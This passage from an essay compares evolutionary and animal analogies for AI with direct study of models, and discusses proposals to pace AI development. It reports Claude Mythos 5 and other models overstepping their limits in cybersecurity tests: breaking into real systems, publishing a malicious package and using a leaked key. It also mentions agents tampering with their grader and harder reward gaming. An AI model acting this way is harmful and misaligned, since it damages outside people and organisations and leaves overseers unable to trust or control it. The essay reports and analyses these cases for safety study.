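One reader agreed that Pope had explained how humans first began accumulating culture, but asked why a second leap followed once enough of these humans lived together. The reader suspected that general facts about human intelligence mattered more than Pope's particular mechanism, so AI might make a similar leap. The mechanism can probably explain much of the second leap, since larger groups with writing lose less of what each generation learns. If so, it also predicts further leaps wherever something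 greatly increases the share of learning that gets passed on.

Pope's argument about goals has a larger gap. Each newborn does learn afresh, but with reward signals that selection tuned in the old environment. A child in a city likes sugar because liking it helped the child's ancestors survive. Pope's account only moves the mismatch from what people learn to what rewards them. AI developers have an advantage here because they choose the rewards and can aim them at human values directly, but they can also choose badly. For example, a reward for finishing a task is easy to define but may not account for the people the task affects.

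AI training has also changed since 2023. Developers now have models reason at length or work through long tasks, and then reward the result, so a model can take many problem-solving steps between one adjustment and the next. In this respect, training now looks more like evolution than it did in Pope's description. In security incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, single runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At Pope's rate of two steps a second, 34 hours is about 245,000 steps, or one five-thousandth of his figure for a human generation. Most of what a model works out during a run is also lost when the run ends, just as most of what a wolf has learned is lost when it dies.

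So the gap has reopened, but at a tiny fraction of its former size. It could widen quickly if agents pooled their learning. If 5,000 agents shared everything they learned over 34 hours, they would match Pope's figure for one person's learning over a 20-year generation. The OpenAI evaluation in which agents tampered with their grader already involved about 1,200. Agents can leave notes and code for later agents, and developers train some new models on the output of old ones. But unlike early human culture, these channels run through computers that the developers own and can inspect.

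Pope himself named a different route to very fast progress, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, and that prospect has moved closer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

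Pope expected safety methods to survive such progress, except those that depend on a model's internal structure. He considered eight methods alongside eleven recent advances in capability and foresaw no catastrophic clash between any method and any advance. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic's newer models do better than Claude Mythos 5 on the behaviour that worried the company most, but Anthropic also says that monitoring models and stopping them from gaming their rewards get harder as models advance.

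None of this fully restores the evolutionary precedent. Pope is right that the human leap had a particular cause, and AI training shares only a little of it. The more modest lesson about goals holds up better, because it requires only a reward that leaves something out.

### Barnett on choosing an analogy

Matthew Barnett objects that people treat analogies of every kind as evidence of what AI will be like, when analogies establish almost nothing about real systems. In 2024 he collected comparisons that well-known people had used for AI, including a superior alien species, an engineered virus and a lion cub that grows up and tears its owner's face off. Another compared AI to an octopus that doesn't exist yet, when people can study only its ancestor, the sea snail. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea or show that something is possible.

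He also thinks people pick the analogy that suits their conclusion. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee could as easily have chosen a golden retriever, and someone who compares it to evolution could have chosen the way a child learns. He says writers who worry about AI readily find the flaws in comparing it to a toaster, and should examine their own analogies just as critically.

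This could affect the eight cases here too. Some are hopeful, but a different eight might have included city rats, which thrive although people poison them, and the dodo, which died out within a century of Dutch sailors landing on Mauritius. Asking which factors produced each outcome helps somewhat, because the same explanation then has to cover both the rat and the dodo. It covers them fairly well, since rats breed fast and learn to avoid traps, and the dodo did neither.

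Barnett wants detailed arguments about AI itself instead of analogies. He also described what he expects, calling it a deliberately evocative picture and not an argument. AI systems would learn from human writing and enter society gradually. People would inspect them and select among them, engineers would directly determine their behaviour, and regulation would increase greatly. One reader objected that this kind of "straightforward extrapolation" is an indirect form of reasoning by analogy, because it also relies on intuitions, which are harder to see than in an explicit analogy.

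Barnett's picture is testable, and two years later parts of it hold up. People do inspect and select AI systems, and regulation is at least under discussion. The claim that engineering directly determines behaviour has held up less well. When Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the faulty reasoning in one of its models, it found no single root cause.

### What direct study has found

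That search followed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

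Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped after it worked out that its target was real, but in most re-runs it kept attacking. A third recognized a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to read evidence in ways that excused what they were doing, and were recklessly willing to cause harm to finish a task.

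The company found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned one. This makes the incidents a fairly close match for the palm grower and a poor match for contraception. The models harmed outsiders while pursuing a goal that people had given them, and nothing in the evidence suggests they had acquired strange goals of their own. Like the grower, they would have given up little by taking more care, since they only had to stop.

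Such behaviour appeared less rare in a separate case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain those actions. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in the public versions, and most users never ask a model to attack anything.

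Some people now argue that evidence of this kind should replace analogies, and for current models it should. Researchers can observe what Mythos 5 does in a security test without an analogy to orangutans. They can also change one fact in the scenario and run it again, which historians can't do with Borneo. Direct study also reveals differences between models that an analogy would miss. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

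But direct study has also produced mistakes. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement and said it shouldn't have relied on a model's own account of its beliefs. Its testing before release had shown no sign of anything this severe. The 30 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this test, that their surroundings were simulated.

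The larger limit is that researchers can study only the models that exist. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

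For the precedent argument, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict itself. The argument applies only if an AI is stronger than humanity and has conflicting aims. The review says, in effect, that AI lacked that strength in July, and it leaves open whether its aims conflict with ours. That reassurance weakens with each more capable model. An analogy that identifies the right causes is still somewhat useful when researchers can't yet test the stronger system, as Franklin's list was before anyone had put up a metal rod.

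### Laws, inspectors and the decision to build

Orangutans had no say in whether humans would exist, but people can pass laws about AI, look inside the systems they build, and decline to build a stronger one. These may be the most important differences between the two cases, because people can use these powers before any AI is strong enough to override people.

In 2026 some of the people building AI began asking for such limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has started working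 with such evaluators.

His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace overall. Governments could block risky training, and a much stronger model could not be used to help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei rejects a general pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

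A fixed wait between models has the most effect when progress is fastest. Suppose each model takes four months to build with help from the one before. Adding a three-month wait to each would reduce the number of new models in two years from six to three. If AI systems became so good at research that each model took only one month, the same wait would reduce the number from 24 to six. The wait doesn't determine how anyone uses the extra time, and it slows only the companies that the law can reach.

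The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that a commercial race is likely to produce bad results, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The incidents give Karpf's doubt some support. According to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

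Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has a more basic disagreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that careful operation solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts it will be enough for superintelligence. He also thinks a company that races to the front to set a good example makes its rivals race too. If he is right, people could still waste the advantage they have over the orangutans, which is that they can inspect and regulate AI.

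The human record is also useful here because it includes people trying to keep a danger under control. Limits on AI would need steady upkeep, as the screwworm barrier did. A company that slows down alone is in much the same position as a farmer who gives up antibiotics while the neighbours keep using them. China's colistin ban avoided that problem by binding all its farmers at once. An AI law that bound every leading company would work the same way, but only within its government's jurisdiction.
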